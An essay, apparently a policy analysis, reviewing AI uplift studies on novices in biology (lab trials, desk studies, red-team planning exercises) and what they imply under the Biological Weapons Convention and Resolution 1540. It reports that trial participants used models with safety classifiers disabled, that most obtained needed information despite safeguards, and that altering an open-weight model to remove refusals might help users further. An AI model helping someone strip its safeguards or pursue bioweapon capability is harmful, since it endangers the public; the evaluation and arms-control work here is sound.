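# What AI uplift studies on novices can tell the Biological Weapons Convention about state programmes

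## The Convention, Resolution 1540 and the measurement of AI uplift

Under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, states give up biological and toxin weapons. An AI uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with an AI system than similar people do without one. Researchers have run several such studies on biological tasks, mostly with participants who have little or no laboratory training, to learn whether AI makes dangerous work easier for people who could not otherwise do it. The Convention, however, binds governments. Anyone applying these studies to the treaty therefore needs to know what it forbids, what a state weapons programme involves and what the studies measure.

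### The treaty and its members

States began signing the Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons, which left states free to prepare them. Several European countries did so in the 1930s and 1940s (Lele, 2025, *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*). The Convention extended the ban to preparation, and its parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The ban covers both the agent (a microbe or a toxin) and any equipment or means of delivery for hostile use. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Biological Weapons Convention*, this was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

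The Convention's ban on biological agents depends on their purpose. A state may keep a dangerous microbe if medical, protective or other peaceful work justifies the type and quantity, and research on defence against biological attack remains lawful. A vaccine institute and a weapons programme can use much of the same equipment and many of the same skills. Seeing a laboratory, or learning that it has begun to use AI, may therefore not be enough for an outsider to tell which of the two it serves.

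Membership of the Convention is close to universal. A United Nations background paper, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025), lists 189 parties and four further states that have signed without ratifying. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 190 parties, but the lower figure fits the record of accessions, in which Comoros became the 188th party in February 2025 and Kiribati the 189th that May. Egypt, Somalia and Syria are among the signatories that have not ratified, and Israel has not signed. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council are parties. Most governments that could run a biological weapons programme have therefore already promised not to, but finding out whether they keep that promise is harder.

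The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing international organisation that verifies compliance. The biological convention's Implementation Support Unit in Geneva has four staff, who support meetings, help states carry out the treaty and handle the exchange of annual reports. These reports, known as confidence-building measures, describe each government's laboratories, defence research, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. As of September 2025, the most reports submitted for a single year was 113, so even in the best year about two parties in five sent nothing. A party that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes that any of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. The parties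 are negotiating over verification and over an advisory mechanism to review science and technology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that, after their August session, they had five negotiating days left to finish proposals for a review conference in 2027.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) obliges all UN members, whether or not they belong to the Convention, to deny support to non-state actors (individuals and groups) who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw such activity and to control the relevant materials. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, trace the resolution to fears about terrorism and proliferation, and to the failure of existing treaties to adequately address terrorist groups seeking such weapons. The resolution leaves the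 Convention's duties unchanged, but Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, describe it as adding legal force to some of them.

### What a weapons programme involves

A state programme is an organised, government-backed effort, and its work falls roughly into five parts. In research, scientists study agents and decide which might serve a military purpose. In development, they turn a laboratory finding into something that behaves the same way each time. Production means making it in quantity and to a consistent standard. Testing and delivery involve combining the agent with a means of spreading it and checking whether the combination works. The fifth part, organisation, is needed throughout, because a government has to find money, recruit and keep staff, divide the work among institutes, hide it from other states and sustain it through changes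 of leadership.

The Convention's verbs follow much of this sequence, from "develop" through "produce" to "stockpile". Its separate mention of delivery also matters, because an agent without a means of dissemination is only part of a weapon. In practice the stages overlap, and a programme may return to research after a failed test.

Dividing a programme into stages is useful because faster work at one stage does not necessarily make the whole programme faster. Suppose a programme takes ten years, two of which are spent on research with nothing else going on at the same time. If AI doubled the speed of research, the programme would take nine years. If AI made research instantaneous, it would still take eight. A large gain on a research task could therefore produce only a small gain for the programme, unless research was holding up everything else. Modest help at the slowest stage may also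 matter more than much greater help elsewhere. An experiment on a single task cannot settle which of these cases applies.

### How an uplift study works

The basic design comes from medicine. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. One group may use an AI system and the internet, while the other (the control group) may use only the internet. Both attempt the same task, and the difference between their scores is the uplift. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more able or more motivated people all end up in one group. The control group has the internet because anyone with a search engine can already find a great deal of biology, and the study is meant to measure what AI adds to that.

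Keeping AI away from a control group takes some effort now that search engines include it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial in which participants received laptops and phones. Firewalls blocked all known AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries that appear above search results. Control participants could still use search engines, databases, textbooks and preprint servers. They could read discussion forums but not post, and they could not use email or messaging to get outside help. Participants were scheduled for five four-hour sessions a week, or up to 160 hours each. The AI group also received training in using the systems, so the trial measured the combined effect of access and training.

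Depending on the task, the score may be the share of questions that a participant answers correctly, or whether a laboratory procedure produced the intended result. The same difference can look large or small depending on how a researcher expresses it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which involved no laboratory work, reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI. That is a gain of about 12 percentage points, or a success rate some 3.4 times as high. The study's headline figure is 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which the interval's label shows to be an odds ratio. Participants gave about one right answer for every 19 wrong ones without AI, and one for about every five wrong with it. The ratio between those odds is close to four, and rounding in the percentages explains the difference from 4.16. All three descriptions are legitimate, but a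 delegate who hears "four times more accurate" may not realise that participants with AI still got most of the answers wrong.

The interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. The whole interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, lies above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the gain. However, the interval applies only to the kind of people and tasks in the study, and does not account for the possibility that professional virologists or a government institute would respond differently to the same tool.

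The problem of chance is easier to see in small trials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees, five with AI and five without, attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Three people with AI completed it on the first attempt, compared with one person without. If AI had made no difference and the same four people would have finished in any case, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues treat the result as consistent with uplift and describe the pilot as too small for statistical significance.

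They also found that choosing the task is the main technical difficulty. A good task, they say, is one that few people in the control group can finish, because if nearly everyone succeeds without AI, AI can't improve the results much. Their own task turned out to be too easy, although staff had helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison less clear. The task should also represent what a particular kind of adversary would do. They note that a test that relies on expensive software or high-end computing would not represent what a lone amateur would do. A government can buy both, so a task that suits a study of amateurs may not represent the work of a state programme well.

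### Kinds of study, AI system and participant

The Los Alamos pilot and the eight-week trial are laboratory trials, in which participants did physical work at a bench. In desk studies, participants answer questions, write plans or solve problems on a computer. Desk studies are cheaper, can cover far more topics, and can include questions about dangerous subjects without anyone handling dangerous materials. But a person who answers correctly on a screen may still be unable to produce a working result, partly because they lack tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and shared work and cannot fully write down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that skill rather than information is often the main barrier for an untrained person, which is why they test people in a laboratory. For safety, however, researchers running laboratory trials must use harmless substitutes and then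 argue that success with the substitute is evidence about the real thing.

The AI systems also differ. A chatbot is a program built on a large language model, which Smith and colleagues define as a type of AI that processes and generates text. It can explain a method, suggest why an experiment failed or summarise a paper, and a person needs no technical background to ask it questions. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data, such as gene and protein sequences, to predict or design molecules or genomes. Its output is usually a sequence, a structure or a score, and the user has to know what to ask for and what to do with the answer. The trials described above tested language models, so their results do not measure what design tools can do. The people who benefit most from a chatbot may not be those who benefit most from a design tool.

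AI systems also differ in who controls them. Some companies keep their models on their own servers, where they can block requests and watch for misuse. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that determine how it behaves), run it privately and alter it. Both chatbots and design tools can be open-weight. A government that wanted to hide its work would have reason to prefer a model whose use no outside company could observe.

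A novice is someone with little or no laboratory training in biology, and a trained scientist has graduate-level or professional experience in the field. Novices can be educated people, as the Los Alamos volunteers were, who worked at a national laboratory and lacked only bench experience. A trained scientist may gain less from a chatbot than a novice does, because the scientist might already know what it would tell a beginner, or may gain more by asking better questions and spotting wrong answers. Only a study of trained scientists can show which effect is stronger on a given task, and even a study of individual scientists leaves out a state programme's funding, equipment and division of labour.

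### The question

Most trials test novices, while the parties to the Convention are governments. A novice working alone is much more like the non-state actors covered by Resolution 1540 than like the staff of a state programme. This is a reason for caution in using the results to draw conclusions about state programmes, but it does not make the trials irrelevant to the treaty.

Lawyers and diplomats can disagree over whether the studies inform the ban on a state's own weapons or mainly the duties to keep such weapons from others. Analysts of past programmes disagree about what limits a state. Some point to organisation and political will, while others give more weight to knowledge and technical skill. There is also disagreement over whether AI gives more help to novices, who start with almost nothing, or to trained and well-funded teams, who can act on what it produces.

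## What trials with novices have found

The largest laboratory trial of AI and novices took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit research group, recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, no participant had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, though half had a background in biological subjects and so probably knew some theory. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to the group with AI and 76 to the control group.

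Participants worked alone on five tasks. The researchers had decided in advance to judge the trial on a core sequence of three: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They told participants the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, were off. A poor result therefore cannot be due to those filters, although a model may still refuse a request because of its training.

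Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI reducing a novice's chances by about three quarters, multiplying them by 2.6, or having any effect in between.

### What the null result rules out

This is a null result, meaning that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. It does not show that AI makes no difference. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put that group ahead, and *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the trial's organiser, Active Site, warns that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

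The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They sized the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The panel was clearly wrong about the AI group, since 27% would have meant about 21 finishers and there were four. It may still have been right about how much AI helps, because it predicted that success would be 2.25 times as likely with AI, which is inside the interval.

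Because so few novices finished, the trial had little power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial like theirs would have detected it about 36% of the time, rising to 73% if AI had tripled them. The null result is therefore evidence against a very large effect, such as AI making novices five times as likely to finish, but only weak evidence against a doubling. Even at the top of the interval, only about 17% of novices would finish with AI if about 6.6% finish without it.

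Results on the separate tasks were slightly more favourable to AI, whose users succeeded more often than the control group in four of the five. The widest gap that the researchers highlight was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. I would not rely on that second comparison, because excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection that random assignment gives against differences between the groups, and one significant result among several tests is not very surprising.

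The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average than the control group. When the researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Because so few people had finished, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model estimates that the success rate with AI on a typical task of this kind is 1.42 times the control rate, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence). It gives a probability of about 85% that AI helps at all. The 1.42 ratio is the trial's best single estimate, and it suggests a modest benefit. But the researchers chose the method after seeing the results, and the estimate assumes that other tasks resemble these five.

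### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One explanation of the null result is that AI gave participants adequate instructions, but they lacked the tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill, to carry them out. If so, better models might not help novices much. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation against the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, an American research institute, conducted the analysis jointly.

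They concentrated on the DNA task. Before doing any bench work, participants had to use a computer to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. In the trial's original records, 60 people in the AI group requested materials for this task, 56 of them requested the right ones, and 12 completed it. On those figures, 44 people had the right materials but failed at the bench.

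The notebooks were evidence against that interpretation. Many of the 56 had requested the right pieces along with others, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a combination that could not work, and another four chose an unsuitable method. The other 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. So 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed had gone wrong in the planning, and the other 17 failed despite a workable plan.

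The models were responsible for at least some of the bad plans. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, as saying that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The DNA task was also the only one of the five in which the AI group did not have the higher success rate. The core sequence required all three of its tasks, so poor advice on this one could have hidden a benefit on the others.

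The reanalysis weakens the null result as evidence that a lack of hands-on skill will hold novices back whatever model they use, because developers can correct a model's wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions much better than the older models did. They expect later trials to find more uplift, but better answers from a model may not lead to better work by a novice. The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who chose a workable plan may have been more capable in general, and nobody can know how the others would have done with the right pieces.

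Bench skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, because beginners usually learn it beside someone experienced, but more than half of the control group managed it without a teacher or AI. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so beginners can apparently learn some of what is called tacit knowledge from videos.

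Romero-Severson and colleagues also ran into wrong advice while preparing their ten-person pilot at Los Alamos. They tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech, and it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. For the pilot itself they used ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model that answered in text. This seemed to solve the problem, but some volunteers found that its long answers slowed the work down. The task was an ordinary exercise with bacteria, so safeguards against dangerous requests probably made little difference.

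Each volunteer had two attempts, and four of the five with AI succeeded at least once. The paper gives the control group's total as three of five, but it describes only two successes, one at the first attempt and another at the second. With five people in each group, either figure is compatible with AI having no effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues report no uncertainty interval, and argue that studies like theirs should record in detail where people fail instead of aiming for statistical significance. The DNA task supports part of that argument, because a count of successes and failures did not show how many participants had gone wrong before reaching the bench. But measuring how much AI helped would still require a large control group.

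### Novices at a desk

AI made a much larger difference on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers 57 novices in two groups. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy or political science answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months. They alternated between working with AI and without it, so each served as their own comparison. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computer-based problems, usually one each, either with AI or without it.

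The models came from the same mid-2025 generation as those in the Active Site trial. Despite safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. The roughly fourfold rise in the odds of a correct answer is hard to explain by chance, so this study, unlike the laboratory trial, gives clear evidence of uplift.

The researchers also had expert scores for four of the eight question sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. But the conditions favoured the novices, because the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the novices had ample time. Some of the novices also had experience of testing language models, which most people lack. Only ten people answered the multiple-choice and written questions, so those results depend on the habits of very few people.

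Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times. Part of the gap between the novices and the models alone arises because the latest models are newer than those the novices used, but the study found the same pattern with the models available at the time. The researchers conclude that participants were not using the systems as effectively as they could have, for instance because of poor strategies.

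Earlier desk research had found less uplift. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a red-team study, in which people play the part of an attacker. Its 36 participants varied in biological experience, so it was not purely a study of novices. They planned a hypothetical attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused their requests. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested a much earlier generation of AI. By 2025, Anthropic's internal trials with novices were finding notable uplift in planning, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter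 safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much newer desk study. The company was about to release Beam, an open-weight model, and wanted to know whether it would help a novice more than Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Twenty people with no scientific education beyond school had five hours to write a plan for recreating a known pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and an expert marked the plans.

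The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One participant using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI describes the difference as not statistically significant and concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot fully support that conclusion because it compared the models only with each other and had no group using the internet without AI. The many zeros suggest that neither model could take a typical novice to a good plan in five hours, but a test on which almost everyone scores zero is poor at detecting smaller amounts of help.

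Refusals may also be part of the reason Beam's users did worse. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Someone who altered Beam to remove its refusals might get further than these participants did.

### Why desk and laboratory results differ

Novices using AI models answered about 3.4 times as many desk-based questions correctly as novices without them. In a laboratory, novices using models of the same generation completed an estimated 1.4 times as many tasks as those without. The people and tasks differed, so the two figures do not measure the gap exactly, but it is large enough to need explaining. The physical skill that laboratory work requires explains only part of it.

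Laboratory work strings many steps together, and a failure at one can undo the rest. If a procedure has ten independent steps and a novice has an 80% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten right is only about 11%. A desk study usually marks each answer separately, so the same person would score 80%. Raising the chance at each step to 85% would nearly double the overall chance, to about 20%, so small improvements in advice could have a large effect over a long procedure. The Active Site data show no sign of this so far, since the estimated benefit for the whole core sequence (1.32 times) was no larger than for a single typical task.

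Test questions also spare the user some work, because an expert has already noticed the problem, described it in technical language and left out what does not matter. A novice at the bench has to do all of that before asking the model anything. Participants in the Active Site trial had four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model. Heavier users of AI were no more successful at growing cells than lighter users, which suggests that more time with a chatbot is not enough to overcome this difficulty.

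Errors also matter more in a laboratory, where a wrong choice of materials can waste days, than in a desk study, where a wrong answer loses one mark. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. The participants' opinions fit this. Between the second and the eighth week, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

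Some of this loss occurs before lab work begins, as the desk study showed when models outscored the novices using them. Better models, or better ways of using them, could recover that part, but they would help less with unsteady hands or contaminated samples. Measuring how much of the loss each cause explains would require a trial that gave participants correct plans from the start.

### Newer models

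The Active Site trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its results were published in February 2026. Four new frontier models with better biological capabilities came out in those six months, according to Hindustan Times. Participants had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only from 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended.

Laboratory trials are slow to organise. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems and helped to set up the Active Site trial, says the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. They had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants before the first session. METR thinks the main obstacle to more such trials is a shortage of people who can run them, not cost. It thinks later trials can be quicker because the organisers have now learned how to run them.

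Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on practical knowledge of laboratory work with human pathogens. All 13 beat the experts' reference score of 31%, scoring between 48.3% and 61%. But high scores are weak evidence of what a novice can do at a bench, because the models in the Active Site trial already did very well on such tests and produced only a modest benefit in the laboratory.

The two laboratory trials described above used models released no later than August 2025, so they may understate what a novice gains from a 2026 model. The transcript analysis gives a specific reason to think so, but does not estimate by how much. Torres has also said that newer models seem less prone to the plausible errors that misled his participants. Active Site has scheduled the results of a follow-up laboratory trial with newer models for later in 2026, and Reflection AI says it is in the early stages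 of laboratory trials with more capable models.

### Work outside the trials

None of these studies followed anyone through a whole project. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and set each task as a separate exercise, so participants never had to combine them. Its study lasted eight weeks, which is long for an experiment with volunteers but short compared with a weapons programme that lasts years. The Los Alamos task took about three days and the Beam exercise five hours.

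The laboratory participants also worked alone. Those in the Active Site trial could not ask outsiders for help, and the Los Alamos researchers kept their volunteers apart. Isolating participants makes it easier to tell what AI contributed, but members of a laboratory team can normally ask a colleague for help or give a difficult step to whoever does it best. AI might add less to a team that already has good advisers, or more to one that can check the AI's answers.

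No study has assessed whether AI could help anyone sustain the necessary conditions for long enough to produce a weapon at scale, according to Hindustan Times. None of the trials tested delivery in practice either. The RAND participants planned a hypothetical attack on paper and did not have to show that their plans would work.

Some of these gaps will be hard to fill. The laboratory trials used harmless materials, and no publicly disclosed experiment has shown whether AI can help people make real pathogens, which may need different handling. Researchers would struggle to test this, because developing the components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Convention.

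## Which legal duties a study of novices can inform

Whether results about novices working alone matter to the Convention depends on how far it holds governments responsible for what private people do. The texts offer support for two plausible answers.

### Two readings

On the counter-terrorism reading, a trial with novices is evidence about terrorists and lone criminals, so it belongs under Resolution 1540. The Convention (BWC) came out of disarmament talks between states, and its central promise concerns their own arsenals. *The Focus and Function of BWC Verification* (Lele, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024) presents four experts' separate views on how states might check one another's compliance. Littlewood, a Canadian policy analyst, calls the treaty "above all else, a disarmament agreement". He sees verification as basically a way to help keep biological weapons out of states' arsenals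 and war plans.

Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’*, adds that only parties can violate the Convention. A terrorist who makes a biological weapon may break national law but not the treaty. The Security Council would also have had less reason to adopt Resolution 1540 if its members had thought the Convention was enough. A delegate who takes this view could accept that chatbots make novices much more dangerous and still want police forces and export-control officials, not the Convention's parties, to respond to the finding.

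On the prevention reading, a party fails in its duties if it builds weapons itself or does too little to stop people on its territory from building them. If AI makes private individuals more capable, laws and controls that used to be enough may no longer be. Ajey Lele, an Indian defence analyst and another of the four experts, wants verification to look for covert work by "State and/or non-State actors". *The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, applies the Convention directly to AI. It counts language models that make weapons easier to develop among the threats the Convention can address, and argues that the growing danger from non-state actors calls for better international arrangements.

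None of these authors discusses uplift trials, so applying their positions to the trials is an inference. The wording of each article of the Convention is a better test of which legal duties the trials can inform.

### Article I: the state's own weapons

Article I bars parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining microbes, other biological agents or toxins whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means disease-preventing). It also bars weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed for using these agents and toxins in war or for any other hostile purpose. The article doesn't list banned microbes or techniques. As Bijl and colleagues point out, the test is purpose, so it applies equally to a pathogen designed with AI and one found in nature.

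The parties have confirmed this at review conferences, where they record agreed understandings of the articles. These commit the parties politically without amending the treaty, and they are good evidence of what governments take the text to mean. The *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference of the States Parties* (2011) applies Article I to all relevant scientific and technological developments, in the life sciences and in other fields. Under that document, the article covers natural and artificial agents, however they are made, whether they harm humans, animals or plants.

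The 2011 document also treats the use of biological weapons "by the States Parties" as a violation of Article I, although the article does not mention use. For use "by anyone", the parties express only their determination to condemn it. The counter-terrorism reading is therefore right about Article I, which restrains only governments.

No uplift study changes what Article I forbids. Developing a biological weapon would be just as illegal if AI cut the time a government needs from six years to 18 months as it would be if AI didn't help at all. Vaccine research would not become a violation because a study showed that AI speeds it up.

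Defining the ban by purpose makes it depend on intent, which is hard to prove, and leaves room for argument about what counts as a biological agent. Bijl and colleagues cite Cuba, which in 1996 accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from aircraft. At the meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands said the Convention does not cover insects. An uplift study measures what people can do with a tool, which is not evidence of what a government intends to do with it, and it does not help settle what counts as a biological agent.

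Faster development would also give the other parties less warning. Each party should submit its confidence-building report by 15 April every year. A six-year programme would run through six of those deadlines, and an 18-month programme through one or two. During the shorter programme, other governments would have fewer chances to notice a missing or inconsistent report, and less time to apply diplomatic pressure or prepare medical defences.

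Under Article XIII, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs summarises it, a party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. If a weapon takes years to develop, a state that starts work only after withdrawing still gives its neighbours years to respond. Faster development would shorten that period, and governments might then rely less on one another's compliance even though their treaty obligations had not changed. How far AI will have these effects depends on how much it helps a state programme, which the trials with novices did not measure.

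### Article III: transfer and assistance

Article III's ban on transfers covers more kinds of recipient than its ban on assistance. A party must not transfer banned items to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes a terrorist group or a private buyer as well as a foreign government. It must also not "assist, encourage, or induce" others to make or acquire them, but here the United Nations treaty text names only "any State, group of States or international organizations". It does not mention individuals, companies or armed groups. UNODA's online summary of the article uses the word "anyone", which is broader than the treaty.

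In 2011 the BWC Review Conference agreed that Article III is comprehensive enough to cover any recipient at the "international, national or sub-national levels". It is unclear whether this closes the gap, because the word "recipient" comes from the transfer clause. A strict reader could conclude that the agreement leaves the assistance clause unchanged, though the parties may have been describing the whole article. This matters for AI because a chatbot gives its users advice, which looks more like assistance than like the transfer of a microbe or equipment.

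### Article IV: private people

Article IV best supports the prevention reading. Each party must take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the activities that Article I forbids to the state itself, from development to retention, within its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The article makes no exception for private people. A government can prohibit something by passing a law, but preventing it also requires measures such as enforcement and secure laboratories.

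The parties were applying Article IV to terrorism before the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. Dando and Pearson (2016) report that the 1996 review conference, eight years before the resolution, stressed the importance of national legislation as a potential way to counter terrorist use. In 2011 the BWC Review Conference called for criminal laws and for protection against the theft of dangerous agents. It also called on parties to apply their laws to what their citizens and companies do abroad, where their constitutions and international law allow. It noted the value of several national measures, including those to "prevent anyone" from developing or using biological weapons.

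Even Littlewood gives verification a secondary purpose, founded on Article IV, of helping governments assess how others are carrying out their obligations. The counter-terrorism reading is therefore wrong if it means that private people fall outside the Convention, but it can still be defended as the more modest claim that their abilities matter to the treaty only through what governments do, or fail to do, about them.

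Uplift studies are relevant to Article IV mainly because it requires states to take "necessary" measures. How much a government needs to do depends partly on how easily people on its territory could make a weapon, and a novice trial provides some evidence about that. Similarly, UNODA's *Guide to Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023) lists the erosion of technological barriers to acquiring and using biological weapons as one reason full national implementation matters so much. However, the guide has no formal legal status, and the treaty sets no level of novice success at which a new measure becomes necessary.

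States parties remain bound by Article IV even if a trial finds no uplift among novices. The duty predates chatbots by decades, and it covers trained scientists, whom such a trial leaves out. At most, such a result could support an argument that a particular new measure, such as a restriction on chatbots, is not yet needed.

### Articles VII, X and XII: help, exchange and review

Article VII requires each party to provide or support help for any party that requests it, if the Security Council decides that the requesting party has been "exposed to danger as a result of violation of the Convention". If only parties can violate the Convention, as Zanders argues, the victims of a private attack might have no claim to help under this article.

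Zanders traces the awkward wording of Article VII, the assistance clause, to the negotiations. Britain proposed the idea in a 1968 working paper, then included it in a draft treaty that also banned biological methods of warfare and provided for investigations of alleged use. Negotiators later dropped those provisions and, for a time, the assistance clause. By the time Morocco proposed restoring it in August 1971, the rest of the treaty had changed. In 2016, two research institutes held an exercise to find out what it would take to trigger Article VII, and the clause's lack of clarity severely hampered decisions.

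The 2011 conference only partly solved the problem. It noted that parties were willing to help a state endangered by the use of biological weapons "by anyone", and accepted that emergency aid could arrive before the Security Council decides. But this willingness does not oblige them to help. A trial showing large uplift could be a reason to prepare for more attacks by individuals or small groups, but it would not show whether the victims have a legal right to help.

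Under Article X, parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and have a right to take part in it. The 2011 conference called this a legal obligation, and agreed that parties should not use Article III to restrict transfers of knowledge and technology for peaceful purposes. However, Shearer, Vahey and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University observe that each party still interprets for itself the article's scope and the standard for complying with it.

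The same uplift result can be evidence under both Article IV and Article X. Growing cells and assembling DNA, two of the tasks in the Active Site trial, are ordinary techniques in medical research. If AI helps beginners with them, a government worried about misuse might want controls, while a country short of trained laboratory staff might want access. The trial figures cannot show which consideration should weigh more.

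Article XII provides for the review conferences and requires them to take account of new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention. It does not limit the review to developments that would help a state build a weapon. Novice trials therefore qualify, if only because they bear on how parties carry out Article IV.

The BWC's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records that the committee reviewing the articles one by one could not reach consensus. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, attributes the failure to a dispute over how to reflect allegations that some states were doing weapons-related research. States last agreed on a declaration about the articles in 2016, so no agreed understanding of them deals with today's chatbots.

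The 2022 conference created a working group to strengthen the Convention. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the group's task includes developing "possible legally-binding measures". CBW Events, which reports on the meetings, lists new science, national implementation and cooperation under Article X among the group's seven topics. The parties could therefore discuss uplift trials either as a scientific development or as a reason to improve national laws.

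### Resolution 1540

Resolution 1540 deals directly with non-state actors, which the UN Security Council defines as individuals or entities "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities that the resolution covers. A novice working alone on a weapon would fit this definition, but so would a professional virologist doing the same or an official acting without permission. Even under Resolution 1540, then, trials with novices provide evidence about only some of the relevant people.

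Staff working on a secret government programme are harder to classify, but the more natural view is that a state programme comes under Article I. Someone could argue that these staff are non-state actors because no authority to break the Convention is lawful. But that argument would treat a government's employees as people acting independently of it, and the resolution's preamble refers to terrorists and illicit trafficking.

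The Security Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allowed it to set binding rules, according to a Chatham House briefing paper. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, locates the legally binding duties in the first three operative paragraphs. Paragraph 1 forbids states from supporting non-state actors who try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 2 requires states to have laws against such activity. Paragraph 3 requires them to control related materials, including through secure storage, border checks and export controls.

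Like Article IV, these duties require a government to outlaw private work on biological weapons and to take practical steps against it, but they differ from Article IV in other respects.

| | Article IV of the Convention | Resolution 1540, paragraphs 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments with the duty | The Convention's 189 parties | All UN members |
| People whose weapons work the state must outlaw | Anyone within its territory, jurisdiction or control, including its own officials | Non-state actors |
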